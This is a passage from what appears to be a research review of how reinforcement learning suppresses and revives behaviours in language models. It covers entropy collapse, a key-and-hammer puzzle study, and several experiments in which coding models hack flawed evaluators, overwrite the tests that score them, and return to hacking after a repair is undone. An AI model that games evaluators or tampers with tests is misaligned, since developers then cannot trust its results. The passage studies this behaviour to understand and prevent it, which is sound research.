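where a and b depend on the model and the training data. At zero entropy, performance reaches its ceiling of b − a. From only the first 36 steps of a run, Cui and colleagues predicted performance over the next 200 to within about one percentage point on average.

A model's entropy falls when training rewards an action that was already likely and rises when it rewards a rare one. Successful attempts consist mostly of likely actions, so reward training usually makes the model more certain. The model then tries fewer alternatives, so fewer of its successes come from rare actions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this feedback loop in a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

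Cui and colleagues slowed the collapse in entropy by limiting updates on the tokens that contributed most to it, and the models then performed better in mathematics. They caution that entropy has behaved differently in studies with other models or training data. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy.

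Average entropy is a poor guide to whether a model will retry a particular action. If the model chooses between two tokens and gives the avoided one a probability of 1 in 1,000, the entropy of that choice is 0.008 nats. At 1 in a million, it is 0.00001 nats. Both would look like zero on a chart, although the retry rates differ by a factor of 1,000. A model can also have high entropy because it varies its wording while always taking the same action. Exploration collapse can suppress an action that the model has never tried, and so has never seen fail, so a drop in entropy does not prove learned futility.

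### Sharpening or discovery

Continued reward training will bring back an avoided action that has become useful only if the training can raise a behaviour from near-zero probability. Researchers disagree about how far it can. Some think the training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. Others think it can discover behaviour that the original model practically never showed. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the question as debated.

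Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A large k can therefore reveal abilities that a single attempt would almost always miss.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reward training. The trained models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when both had many attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts solved about 9 per cent more problems before training than after. On a difficult mathematics competition, the original model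 could solve almost every problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues then made the trained model's choices more random until its entropy matched the original's. It still solved fewer problems than the original, so the loss of entropy can explain only part of the difference.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that such totals can hide real discoveries. Their 7-billion-parameter model initially failed all 256 attempts at each of 265 test problems. After two passes through the training data, it solved 70 of them at least once in 256 attempts. By the twentieth pass, it could still solve only 38, and it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems it had originally been able to solve.

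Some of the gains are due to luck. If a model solves a problem once in 512 attempts, half made before training and half after, that success is as likely by chance alone to come after training as before. Of the 70 newly solved problems, 43 were solved only once and just 3 were solved five or more times. The evidence for the losses is stronger, because 32 of the 152 lost problems had been solved at least five times before training.

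Yuan and colleagues also trained the model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed. Afterwards, it could solve more of the harder problems within 256 attempts than the original model could. Ordinary GRPO would teach the model nothing from such problems, but here every failure counted as −1 regardless of how the other attempts turned out. Training therefore made the model's usual wrong answers less likely and unusual answers, including the right one, more likely. Punishing failure in this way could bring back an abandoned action before it has earned any reward.

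Zhou looked at problems that a model initially solved in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts but had a fair chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. A suppressed skill would show up on these problems. After GRPO training, the model kept only about 19 per cent of its original entropy on them and solved many fewer. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the paper gives an average of 654 lost problems in this category but only 201 across all categories. Most of the loss was prevented by training on the easier problems as usual while keeping the model close to its original behaviour on the harder ones.

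The evidence for discovery comes from training that lasts longer or gives the model some initial help. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on varied tasks for an unusually long time. They limited how far it could drift from a reference copy, which they reset periodically. The trained model solved some problems that the original failed no matter how many attempts it had.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming tasks on which no attempt passed all the tests. The experimenters first gave partial credit for each test passed, then returned to rewarding only complete solutions. The model succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time for about 450 steps, then suddenly found the main strategy and went on to solve nearly all of the tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a little guidance from a teacher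 can produce the first successes, after which reward training alone reinforces the new reasoning.

Researchers also disagree about how much help is necessary. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen examples of two-part problems learned through rewards to solve problems with three to five parts. A model without such examples did not improve, even though it could solve the parts separately. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) is more optimistic and argues that practice on solvable parts can build chains of reasoning that were absent from the original model.

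These results conflict less if the outcome depends on how often the model happens to succeed early in training. Testing this requires knowing and adjusting the model's initial chance of trying the right action, which is hardly possible with a model trained on ordinary text.

### A locked chest, a key and a hammer

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues built such models from scratch in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026). The models play short text puzzles in which obstacles, such as a locked chest, block the way out of a room. Two tools, such as a key and a hammer, lie next to each obstacle. Normally the key opens the chest 80 per cent of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world, the hammer opens the chest and the key never does. A model earns a reward of 1 if it leaves the room within a step limit.

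The hammer is a bit like the handle of the locked door. It is useless on most chests, but after the change it is the only thing that works. Unlike with the door, the model gets a clue, because the key keeps failing. A failed key always produces the message "nothing", so one failure might just be bad luck.

If a fraction ν of chests have changed, then after k failures of the key, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this chest is one of them as

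π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k)

If ν is 5 per cent, the probability π rises to 21 per cent after one failure, 57 per cent after two and 87 per cent after three. When the model has only one try left, the key succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π. The hammer is the better choice once π exceeds about 0.44, which here takes two failures.

For pre-training, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wrote out 9 million games played by a scripted "Bayesian player", who picks up the hammer after k failures with probability π(k). They trained models with 10.7 million parameters to predict the text of these games. They then measured each model's switch probability:

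s(k) = p(hammer) / (p(hammer) + p(key))

The models imitated the player closely. For a rule that changes 5 per cent of the time, the probability of switching was 22 per cent after one failure and 56 per cent after two.

The models then went through reward training with a simple form of GRPO that does not divide the advantage by σ. This training lowered their probability of switching away from the key after one failure from 22 to 10 per cent, but raised it after two failures from 56 to 77 per cent. The models therefore did not simply learn to stick to the key, even though it wins most games. When the rule changes 30 per cent of the time, a single failure justifies switching, and training raised the probability of switching after one failure from 67 to 84 per cent. On new problems, the training closed between 74 and 95 per cent of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible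 policy.

### When pre-training makes the switch rare

In all these games, the models had many examples of the Bayesian player switching at the right moment. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then made such examples rarer by mixing in games by a second player, who keeps trying the key until it has failed four times, which is too late to win under the step limits used in reward training. Depending on the mixture, the Bayesian player's early switch made up between 1 in 23 and 1 in 23,000 of the decisions after two failures.

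The experiment tested seven levels of rarity, with 30 training runs at each. At the most common level, 21 of the 30 runs learned to switch to the hammer. At the three rarest levels, where the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of the 90 runs learned it. Training even reduced the small probability that the original models gave the hammer by between a quarter and a half. The models kept winning games with the key, which gained probability, and almost never used the hammer at a moment when it would have won.

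Each run included nine rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. In 138 of the 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools on none of the rules, in 53 it learned to switch on all nine, and in only 19 did it learn to switch on some. The models that learned to switch evidently picked up a general habit of trying the other tool after the usual one fails. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during reward training, yet its switch probability for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. A model that succeeds with similar actions elsewhere can therefore stop avoiding an action without having tried it since it began to work, and a developer who monitors only attempts at that action would get no warning.

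### Counting successful groups

Among runs with equally rare switches, some learned and others did not. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict a run's chances before it began by calculating the expected number of successful groups, meaning groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. For G groups of N attempts, each with a chance q of switching and winning, this number is

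D = G × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

They calculated q from the original model for each problem separately and added up the results. In the 400 runs they used to fit the relationship, 35 expected successful groups gave a run even odds of learning to switch. About 10 gave it one chance in ten, and about 80 gave it nine in ten. The fitted curve is

chance of learning = 1 − e^(−e^(3.47 × log₁₀ D − 5.75))

An ordinary run in the study makes 102,400 attempts, in 6,400 groups of 16. The table applies both formulas to such a run, assuming for simplicity that q is the same for every problem.

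| Chance q that an attempt switches and wins | Expected successful groups | Chance that the run learns to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1 | 0.3 per cent |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 10 per cent |
| 0.0003 | 31 | 42 per cent |
| 0.001 | 102 | 97 per cent |

In the actual puzzles, switching can win only on the changed chests. If these make up 5 per cent of the problems, an average q of 0.001 means that q is 0.02 on each changed chest and zero on the others. Only 320 of the 6,400 groups then involve a changed chest, and the expected number of successful groups is 88 instead of 102.

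Group size matters much more in this case. If the developers divide the same 102,400 attempts into groups of 4, they can expect about 99 groups to contain a success. With groups of 256, only 20 groups involve a changed chest, so at most 20 can contain a success, and nearly all of them would. The expected number of winning attempts is about 102 either way, but most of them are wasted in the large groups, because a second winner in a group adds little to what the model learns.

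In the experiments with the switch at its most common level, 9 of 10 runs learned it with groups of 4, 9 of 10 with groups of 16, 3 of 10 with groups of 64, and 1 of 10 with groups of 256. When the experimenters kept groups of 256 but showed the models the same 400 problems eight times each instead of once, all 10 runs learned to switch. Each repeat gives the model another chance to succeed, so even a few problems can be enough if training repeats them.

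### A larger budget brings the action back

The count predicted that the 90 runs had failed because they were too short, not because reward training cannot recover a behaviour below a certain probability. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues returned to the models that had seen the switch in 1 of 232 decisions and gave them four or eight times as much training. This time 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, close to the 15.1 that the formula had predicted. For a switch ten times rarer still, the formula predicts that half the runs would succeed with about 40 times the original amount of training, but nobody has tested that.

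When q is small, the expected number of successful groups is roughly G × N × q. An action that is ten times rarer therefore needs about ten times as many attempts, the same inverse relation as in recovery at the locked door. This kind of avoidance lasts for only a limited amount of training, so developers who keep training can end it without noticing, and sooner than the formula predicts. With the number of groups held constant, 6 of 10 runs learned to switch when the model saw each problem once, and all 10 did when it saw each problem 32 times. The formula leaves out the effect of practice, which raises the chance of success the next time the model sees the same problem.

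A run can switch successfully at least once without ever learning to switch. When q is 0.00001, the run's chance of learning is 0.3 per cent, according to the table, but the chance that at least one of its 102,400 attempts switches and wins is about 64 per cent.

This study bears on learned futility but doesn't test it directly. The models avoided the hammer mainly because they had seldom seen anyone use it in time, not because their own attempts had failed. The most relevant experiment continued 30 runs that had failed to learn the switch. After 1,400 more steps, 21 of them had learned it, compared with 9 of 10 runs that started from the original models. The earlier training had not clearly made recovery harder, although with so few runs a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. The mix of normal and changed chests also stayed the same throughout. A direct test would first train a model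 in a world where the hammer never works, then introduce the changed chests and count how many successful groups the model needs to learn the switch.

The threshold of 35 successful groups is specific to this world and this way of training. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues changed the training setup in twelve ways and found that the number of successful groups still predicted the outcome better than the number of problems or winning attempts, but the threshold changed. With a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, a run needed two to three times as many successful groups. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model raised the number needed by about half, and so did dividing the advantage by σ, as standard GRPO does. They did not test PPO, the method that trained the Craftax agents.

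Their models are also tiny, with between 1.3 and 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of only 108 words and symbols. Model size made no detectable difference within that range, but this is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tried the puzzles on OLMo-3-7B, a public model with 7 billion parameters that had learned about keys and chests from ordinary text. After a single failure, its final version switched tools 95 per cent of the time when its prior knowledge weakly favoured the usual tool, and 74 per cent of the time when that preference was strong. But it won only 60 per cent of the normal games, mostly because it replied with invalid moves, so they could not run the reward training on it.

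## Reward hacking after the evaluator changes

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model's reward may depend on an evaluator, a program that tests its code, and the model may find a way to make the evaluator report success when the code is wrong. Reward hacking is a natural way to test learned futility in language models because an experimenter can repair the evaluator so that an exploit stops earning reward, then bring the flaw back. In terms of the hallway example, the exploit corresponds to the door, honest work to the detour, and the repair to the lock.

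Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measure how strongly training favours an exploit by its exposure, the number of rewarded exploits to expect in each training step:

exposure = N × p × a

Let *N* be the number of answers the model generates per step, *p* the probability that an answer uses the exploit, and *a* the probability that the evaluator accepts such an answer. The exposure, *N* × *p* × *a*, is the expected number of accepted exploits per step. With 256 answers, a *p* of 3 per cent and an *a* of 60 per cent, it is about 4.6. A repair cuts *a* to zero at once, but *p* falls only with further training, and this fall is learned futility. If the flaw returns, *a* jumps back up, while *p* starts from the level it reached during the repair period.

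In most of these experiments, the model has already succeeded with the exploit before the exploit stops working, whereas the agent at the locked door had no earlier success.

### Closing the flaw and reopening it

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter coding model on competition problems. The evaluator that set the rewards ran an incomplete set of tests and had three known flaws, each of which allowed a different type of exploit. A second, complete evaluator measured whether the programs worked. An answer counted as a hack if it scored at least 80 per cent with the flawed evaluator and less than 10 per cent with the complete one.

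The model got better at programming at first, and its pass rate with the complete evaluator peaked at 49 per cent around step 100. The pass rate then fell to 12 per cent as hacking became more common. At about step 164 the hack rate reached 25 per cent, which Beigi and colleagues treat as the start of sustained hacking. At about step 180, when 40 per cent of answers were hacks, they copied the model and continued to train the copies with different evaluators. They gave the copies no information about the change.

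Three of the copies trained with two of the three flaws closed. Within 60 steps, exploits of the remaining type made up between 49 and 61 per cent of all answers, depending on which flaw was still open, so there was more hacking than before the repair. The model had not learned to avoid exploits in general, and the failure of two types gave it no reason to avoid the third.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports a similar result from longer training with repeated patches. In environments about drug patents and credit cards, the exploits changed to fit the wording of each patch but kept their underlying structure. Lyu and colleagues could often predict which exploit would take hold when another was unavailable. In four runs they used a rule to reject one exploit from the start, and their exposure scores correctly predicted the first successful exploit in three of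 them.

A correct evaluator had a much larger effect. The hack rate fell nearly sevenfold in the first 20 steps, from 40 to 6 per cent, but only halved over the next 60, to 3 per cent. Avoidance of the locked door also developed more slowly as attempts became rarer.

After 80 steps, Beigi and colleagues brought back the flawed evaluator. The hack rate reached 25 per cent again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Even a frozen copy, unable to relearn anything, would still have produced hacks in about 3 answers out of 100, and the flawed evaluator would have accepted them.

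### Suppressed use or lost knowledge

The low hack rate under the correct evaluator could mean that the model had forgotten the exploits or had merely stopped using them. To investigate, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of programs that fooled the flawed evaluator. They asked whether each program solved the task, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and what mechanism would explain the mismatch. Two other language models marked the answers from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of programs for which the model earned at least 4 on all three questions.

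The probe score was 0.74 when they made the copies. It ended at 0.71 under the correct evaluator and at 0.73 in a copy trained with all three flaws closed. Only random rewards, unrelated to answer quality, lowered it substantially. They brought it down over 70 steps to about 0.15, the level Beigi and colleagues give for an honest model.

They conclude that correct scoring suppressed use of the exploits without measurably reducing the ability to carry them out. This resembles extinction in animals, where an old response can return because the animal has not forgotten it.

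However, the probe questions give the model a finished exploit, so a high score shows that it can still recognise and explain an exploit, not that it would produce one unprompted. Models with higher probe scores also don't always hack more. When Beigi and colleagues repeated the training with other models, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct had the highest probe score, 0.82, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models in the comparison.

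In another experiment, Beigi and colleagues identified directions in the network's internal activity that corresponded to the three abilities, then removed those directions while the model worked. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without an evaluator fell only from 61 to 59 per cent. The removal also increased ordinary failures. The model already hacked often, since its hack rate must have been at least 26 per cent to fall by that much. The result doesn't show that the same directions caused the rebound from 3 per cent.

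### How much the starting rate explains

The comparison between 22 steps and 164 probably exaggerates the effect of lasting knowledge, because 3 per cent of answers were already hacks when the rebound started, while the original model had to find the exploits first. A fairer comparison would use the number of steps the original model took to get from 3 to 25 per cent.

In the two-action hallway, recovery time was roughly inversely proportional to the starting probability. If hacking followed the same rule and took 22 steps to rise from 3 to 25 per cent, a model that started at about 0.4 per cent would need 164 steps, and the starting rate alone would explain the whole difference. But if every step multiplied the odds of hacking by the same factor, the original model would have had to start at about 7 hacks per billion answers to take that long. In that case, something besides the starting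 rate would almost certainly have sped up the rebound.

The results of Lyu and colleagues support the first rule. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the evaluator. Such evaluators sometimes accept empty or meaningless answers as correct. Before the reward training, they added different amounts of 14 kinds of these answers to the model's fine-tuning data, which changed how often the model produced them. In all 12 main runs where exploitation took hold, the exploit with the highest exposure took hold first. The number of steps this took was almost exactly inversely proportional to the exploit's exposure, with a slope of −1.03 on a logarithmic plot.

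In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers at the AI company Prime Intellect asked a 1-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for including a particular word. They repeated this with words that differed in how often the model used them before training.

| Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
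|---|---|
| 0.16 per cent | more than 100 |
| 0.31 per cent | 45 |
| 0.47 per cent | 44 |
| 1.56 per cent | 18 |
| 7.81 per cent | 11 |

Raising the starting rate fivefold, from 0.31 to 1.56 per cent, made training only two and a half times faster. If the same relation held for the coding model, a training time of 164 steps would correspond to a starting rate of around 0.1 per cent. That is lower than the 0.4 per cent from the hallway rule but still quite possible for an untrained model.

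How quickly a model comes to reward hack depends on more than its initial hack rate. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on coding tasks with two kinds of flawed evaluator and recorded when at least half of a model's attempts became hacks. Some models with a higher initial hack rate took longer to reach that point. The time also varied with the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate, and between repeated runs with the same settings.

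The first learning phase took more than seven times as long as the rebound. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to estimate the typical onset in five others with the same settings, the average error was about 24 per cent, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the fast rebound. But the rebounding model differed from the original in its programming skill and practice with the exploits, and either could have affected the speed.

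Beigi and colleagues offer some evidence that a model's understanding matters beyond its current hack rate. They compared 200 versions of models saved before sustained hacking began. Among versions with a hack rate below 5 per cent, those with low probe scores averaged a hack rate of 5 per cent after 20 more steps, while those with high scores averaged 37 per cent. However, the initial hack rates within this group could still have differed widely, for example from 0.1 to 4 per cent. If versions that hacked more also had higher probe scores, the scores may have partly served as a finer measure of the hack rate.

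The copy trained with random rewards could help to settle this, but Beigi and colleagues restored the flawed evaluator only for the copy trained under correct scoring. The random-reward copy produced hack-like answers 4 to 7 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the other copy, but its probe score was far lower. If only the hack rate affects relearning, the random-reward copy should return to hacking at least as quickly as the other under the flawed evaluator. A slower return would suggest that the knowledge measured by the probes speeds up relearning, provided that the hack-like answers were real exploits and not bad programs that happened to pass the incomplete tests.

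### Models whose first exploits failed

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied models that failed at an exploit before they succeeded. They used GRPO to train Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, with about 4 and 3 billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems. The models could overwrite the tests that scored them, though nothing in the instructions suggested doing so. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test.

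Training went through three phases:

- In roughly the first 10 steps, many answers tampered with the tests. Most of these attempts failed because the models wrote new tests that their own programs could not pass.
- From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly returned to honest work, but they seldom solved the problems.
- After about step 25, tampering returned in a different form, which removed any real check on the program. It soon dominated training.

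Both models showed this pattern with each of five random seeds. After 200 steps, with the tests still open to tampering, Phi hacked 99.9 per cent of new problems and Llama 78.9 per cent. When Wu and Tang blocked access to the tests, Phi solved only 1.2 per cent of the problems and Llama 1.9 per cent. When the models trained without access from the start, Phi solved 15.2 per cent and Llama 6.8 per cent.

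The environment did not change during these runs, so the flaw was open from the first step and the later method would have worked then too. As in learned futility, the models stopped trying to exploit the flaw because their attempts earned too little, but here the attempts failed because the models lacked skill. They stopped for only about 15 steps, or 3,840 answers. A developer who looked only at those answers might have concluded that the models had learned to leave the tests alone.

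Wu and Tang suggest that honest practice in the second phase may have helped the models understand what a passing answer looks like, and so made their exploits more effective. Alternatively, the models may have occasionally produced the successful kind of exploit all along, and training amplified it once it began to earn rewards. The experiments don't separate these explanations. In either case, the models did not need a change in the environment to resume hacking, because they had only learned that one method failed.

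### When honest work earns too little

In the hallway, a policy gradient learner becomes more likely to return to the door when a detour earns less reward than expected. Wu and Tang tested whether a shortage of reward for honest behavior had a similar effect on their models.

They first replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi kept solving problems honestly and never returned to hacking. Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to hacking.

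Easier problems differ from hard ones in many ways, so Wu and Tang then limited the honest reward directly. The models produced 256 answers per step, but at most C correct ones could influence the update. As Wu and Tang lowered C from 50 to 10, the honest phase got shorter and successful hacking began sooner in both models. This is stronger evidence because the problems and the evaluator's flaw stayed the same.

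GRPO reinforces an exploit more strongly when honest answers fail. An exploit that earns the only reward in a group of eight gets the advantage of about 2.65 calculated earlier, but if five honest answers also earn 1, its advantage drops to about 0.58. Lyu and colleagues compared problems that their untrained model solved about 17 per cent of the time with problems it solved about 76 per cent of the time. Exploitation took hold only on the hard problems in 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, and only on the easy problems in none.

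*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a weaker effect in another coding environment. Without monitoring, the model learned to hack in all ten runs on a hard problem set and in six of ten on an easier set. Before training, it solved 20 per cent of the hard problems and 49 per cent of the easier ones. Across runs with and without monitors, hacking began about 70 steps later on the easier set. Extending training on that set from 400 to 800 steps changed the results only slightly, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking by a few hundred steps.

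However, easy tasks can encourage hacking. In another experiment, Prime Intellect gave a model writing tasks with explicit requirements, such as sentence length, and added a hidden reward for using the word "silver". The table shows how the speed of hacking depended on the reward for the stated task.

| Reward for the stated task | Steps until half the answers contained the hidden word |
|---|---|
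| Almost out of reach, because every requirement had to be met | 38 |
| At its maximum from the start, with only the easiest requirement | 47 |
| At its maximum from the start, because any one requirement was enough | 51 |
| Open to gradual improvement, with all requirements | 58 |
| Open to gradual improvement, with seven requirements | 77 |

These results probably differ from those in programming because of how the rewards combine. In the coding environments, a correct program and a successful hack earn the same reward, so a model that can solve every problem gains nothing by hacking. Prime Intellect's hidden word earns reward on top of the honest score, so a model that already has the maximum honest score can earn more only through the hidden word.

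Prime Intellect also found that trying to discourage an exploit can backfire. The researchers added a rule against using the letter "v", which ruled out the word "silver". But the hidden reward for "silver" remained, and the rule made the stated task harder. The model then learned to include "silver" more readily than before. A fix makes an exploit futile only if the exploit no longer earns a net reward.

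The order of the problems also matters. Deng and colleagues found that hacking began earlier when problems were arranged from easy to hard than under many other orders. They suggest that when hard problems come late in training, the model produces few correct answers to compete with an exploit it has already discovered. An avoided exploit could therefore return when a developer makes the tasks harder, even if the evaluator stays the same.

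Still, hacking can return without a severe shortage of honest reward. When Beigi and colleagues restored the flawed evaluator, the model went back to hacking even though the share of fully correct programs had recovered to nearly 49 per cent, about the same as the best result from the original run. It may have begun with the half of the problems it couldn't solve, since honest attempts at those would have earned little reward.

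### Past success and past failure

A model that has succeeded at an exploit should return to it more easily than one that has only failed at it, because the successes made the exploit highly probable at some point and gave the model practice at carrying it out.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without earlier examples of successful hacking. The task was to combine given numbers to reach a target, but a model could also alter the problem or the program that checked the answer. Only two of the eight models trained directly with rewards learned to hack. The other six improved at the task despite the flaw.

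Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that had not learned to hack and, before reward training, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, of which about 1.2 per cent were hacks. The models' hack rates were still close to zero when reward training started, but most of those with 7 or 8 billion parameters began to hack within 100 steps, though Llama-3.1-8B did not. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data of the model that had been most prone to hacking, its hack rate stayed near zero throughout.

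The examples seem to have supplied a particular exploit as well as making hacking more likely. One model that had seen them almost always tampered with the checking program, while one that had learned to hack through rewards alone changed the problem instead. But the models that saw examples had learned from another model's successes rather than their own, and the comparison models had not necessarily tried to hack and failed.

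Lyu and colleagues also reported a null result for a model that had seen no examples. With an evaluator known to be vulnerable, the model gave only 5 exploitable answers in 76,800 attempts and did not learn to exploit the flaw within 300 steps. Its probability p of trying the exploit was so small that an easily fooled evaluator made no difference in a run of that length. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether failures have a lasting effect.

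Wu and Tang's models failed repeatedly and still returned to hacking within about 15 steps, but they switched to a method that had worked all along. That figure can't be compared directly with the 22 steps that Beigi and colleagues measured after restoring exploits that had stopped working. Past success may also matter without any change to a model's weights, since *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that models with a memory of earlier games almost always hack again after doing so once.

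None of these experiments first trains a model while an exploit always fails and then makes that exploit work. Beigi and colleagues came close when they closed all three flaws for one copy of the model. Reopening those flaws would show what happens when a developer's patch stops working, though this model too would have a history of success. The correct evaluator used before the actual rebound made a broader change than closing the flaws, because it also stopped rewarding programs that passed only the incomplete tests.

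An experimenter could test this directly by training two models, one with the flaw fixed from the start and one that learns to exploit the flaw before it is fixed. Training would continue until both models attempted the exploit equally often. The experimenter would then restore the flaw and count the steps until each model hacked regularly. Because both models would start with the same rate of attempts, that rate could not explain any difference in the counts. Forcing some attempts before restoring the flaw would show whether the models also differed in skill.

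## Language-model agents that learn of a change without trial and error

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running programs, editing files or calling online services. At each step, the model reads its context (all the text currently available to it) and produces the next action. Its weights usually stay fixed while it works. Even so, a one-line notice that the door is now unlocked could lead it to go through, while an agent with fixed weights and no memory would keep walking past.

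A language-model agent can learn of a change from an error message, documentation, its own notes from an earlier task or another agent's work. It can also infer a change from indirect evidence, as the models of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did when they switched to the hammer after the key had failed. None of this needs further training, unlike the return to hacking that Beigi and colleagues measured.

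Agents usually act on specific news of a change when they see it, but they often don't look for it.

### A tool that begins to work

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) comes closest to testing learned futility within a single conversation. The agents scheduled meetings with three groups of tools, A, B and C, whose descriptions gave no hint of which group worked. Calls to a broken group returned only a failure notice. Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then continued each conversation in three separate versions. B kept working in the first, A replaced it in the second, and C worked for the first time in the third. The table shows how often an agent went the next 25 turns without calling any tool from the working group.

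| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 per cent | 0 per cent | 13 per cent |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 per cent | 25 per cent | 34 per cent |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0 per cent | 0 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19 per cent | 17 per cent | 57 per cent |

Every model missed C more often than A, so the models returned more readily to a tool that had worked once than to one that had never worked. GPT-5.5 did best largely because it kept calling several groups at once, which wastes calls but detects a repair.

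These figures can include agents that had tried C and failed as well as agents that had never tried it, so agents may have missed C for two different reasons. The agents also had a clue that the hallway doesn't provide, because B broke at the moment C started to work, as if the detour had closed when the door opened. If B had kept working, an agent would have had little reason to try C.

In another branch, A came back at turn 41 and C began to work only at turn 66. Three of the four models missed C more often than when it began to work at turn 41, and GPT-5.5's miss rate rose from 13 to 31 per cent. A longer record of failure might deepen the avoidance, though MiMo missed C less often and there were only 16 runs per model. Ye concludes that the length of the history adds little beyond the latest change.

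A general instruction ended the avoidance in two models. Ye told the agents to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek then never missed C in the periods when it had just begun to work. MiMo and Gemini barely improved on Ye's overall measure of adaptation, and MiMo missed C slightly more often than before. The instruction didn't mention C, so a developer could bring back an abandoned action with a prompt written for another purpose.

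Failures within a conversation don't reliably lead agents to avoid what failed. In *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), agents retried the same failed tool in about 47 per cent of cases, whether or not they went on to complete the task. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes agents that kept querying a source after judging it useless, even when they could see a running count of those judgments. By contrast, *ComplexMCP* (2026) found that models tend to abandon a whole task after a temporary tool error, and an agent that has given up will not notice that the tool has recovered.

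### Notes that outlast the facts

An agent that keeps notes can carry a belief that an action is futile from one conversation to the next. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a simulated body on an island and left them for 30 hours without a task. The conversation restarted every hour, so only the agents' own text files carried over. One agent recorded as fact that a certain rock could not be placed. It later tried again at a greater height, succeeded, and then used the rock for climbing and building.

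The rock had not changed. The agent had apparently drawn a general rule from a failure in particular circumstances, much as failures on bare floor made the Craftax agents less likely to take an action that works on ladders. Its instructions described it as curious and easily bored, which may have encouraged the second try. In a separate test, Cloos and colleagues deleted a false belief from an agent's notes and its performance improved. Editing one line of a file can therefore end avoidance that depends on a note.

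An outdated warning can also persist because the agent never checks it. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models six one-line memories about a company's past decisions. One recorded that a targeted discount had lost customers and should not be used again. A newer record had withdrawn that advice, but a model could see it only by looking up the memory's source, and it could look up the sources of only two memories. A competitor had cut its prices, which made the discount tempting.

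The models looked up the source of the warning in about one case in five. They followed out-of-date warnings in 77 per cent of cases in the main run and 75 per cent in a repeat. In the main run, all 32 decisions by models that chose to look up the source agreed with the new record, compared with 2 of the 118 decisions by models that did not. When Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups to show every model the new record, 145 of 150 decisions followed it.

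The models avoided the discount because a note called it harmful and prohibited it, so this is not learned futility in the strict sense. Models might check a note more or less often if it said only that an action never works. But the experiment separates two steps that matter for any belief stored as text, finding a correction and acting on it. The models were unlikely to find the correction, but almost certain to act on it once they found it. Small changes also had a large effect on whether they looked for it. With four lookups instead of two, the models checked the warning 89 per cent of the time.

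### Old habits and early choices

Success can stop an agent from looking for changes, just as a discouraging note can. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models complete a task with a calendar, task list or mail service, then changed one detail of the service without telling the models and gave them a similar task. In one case, the field for a meeting's participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". The service still accepted the old name but saved the meeting without participants.

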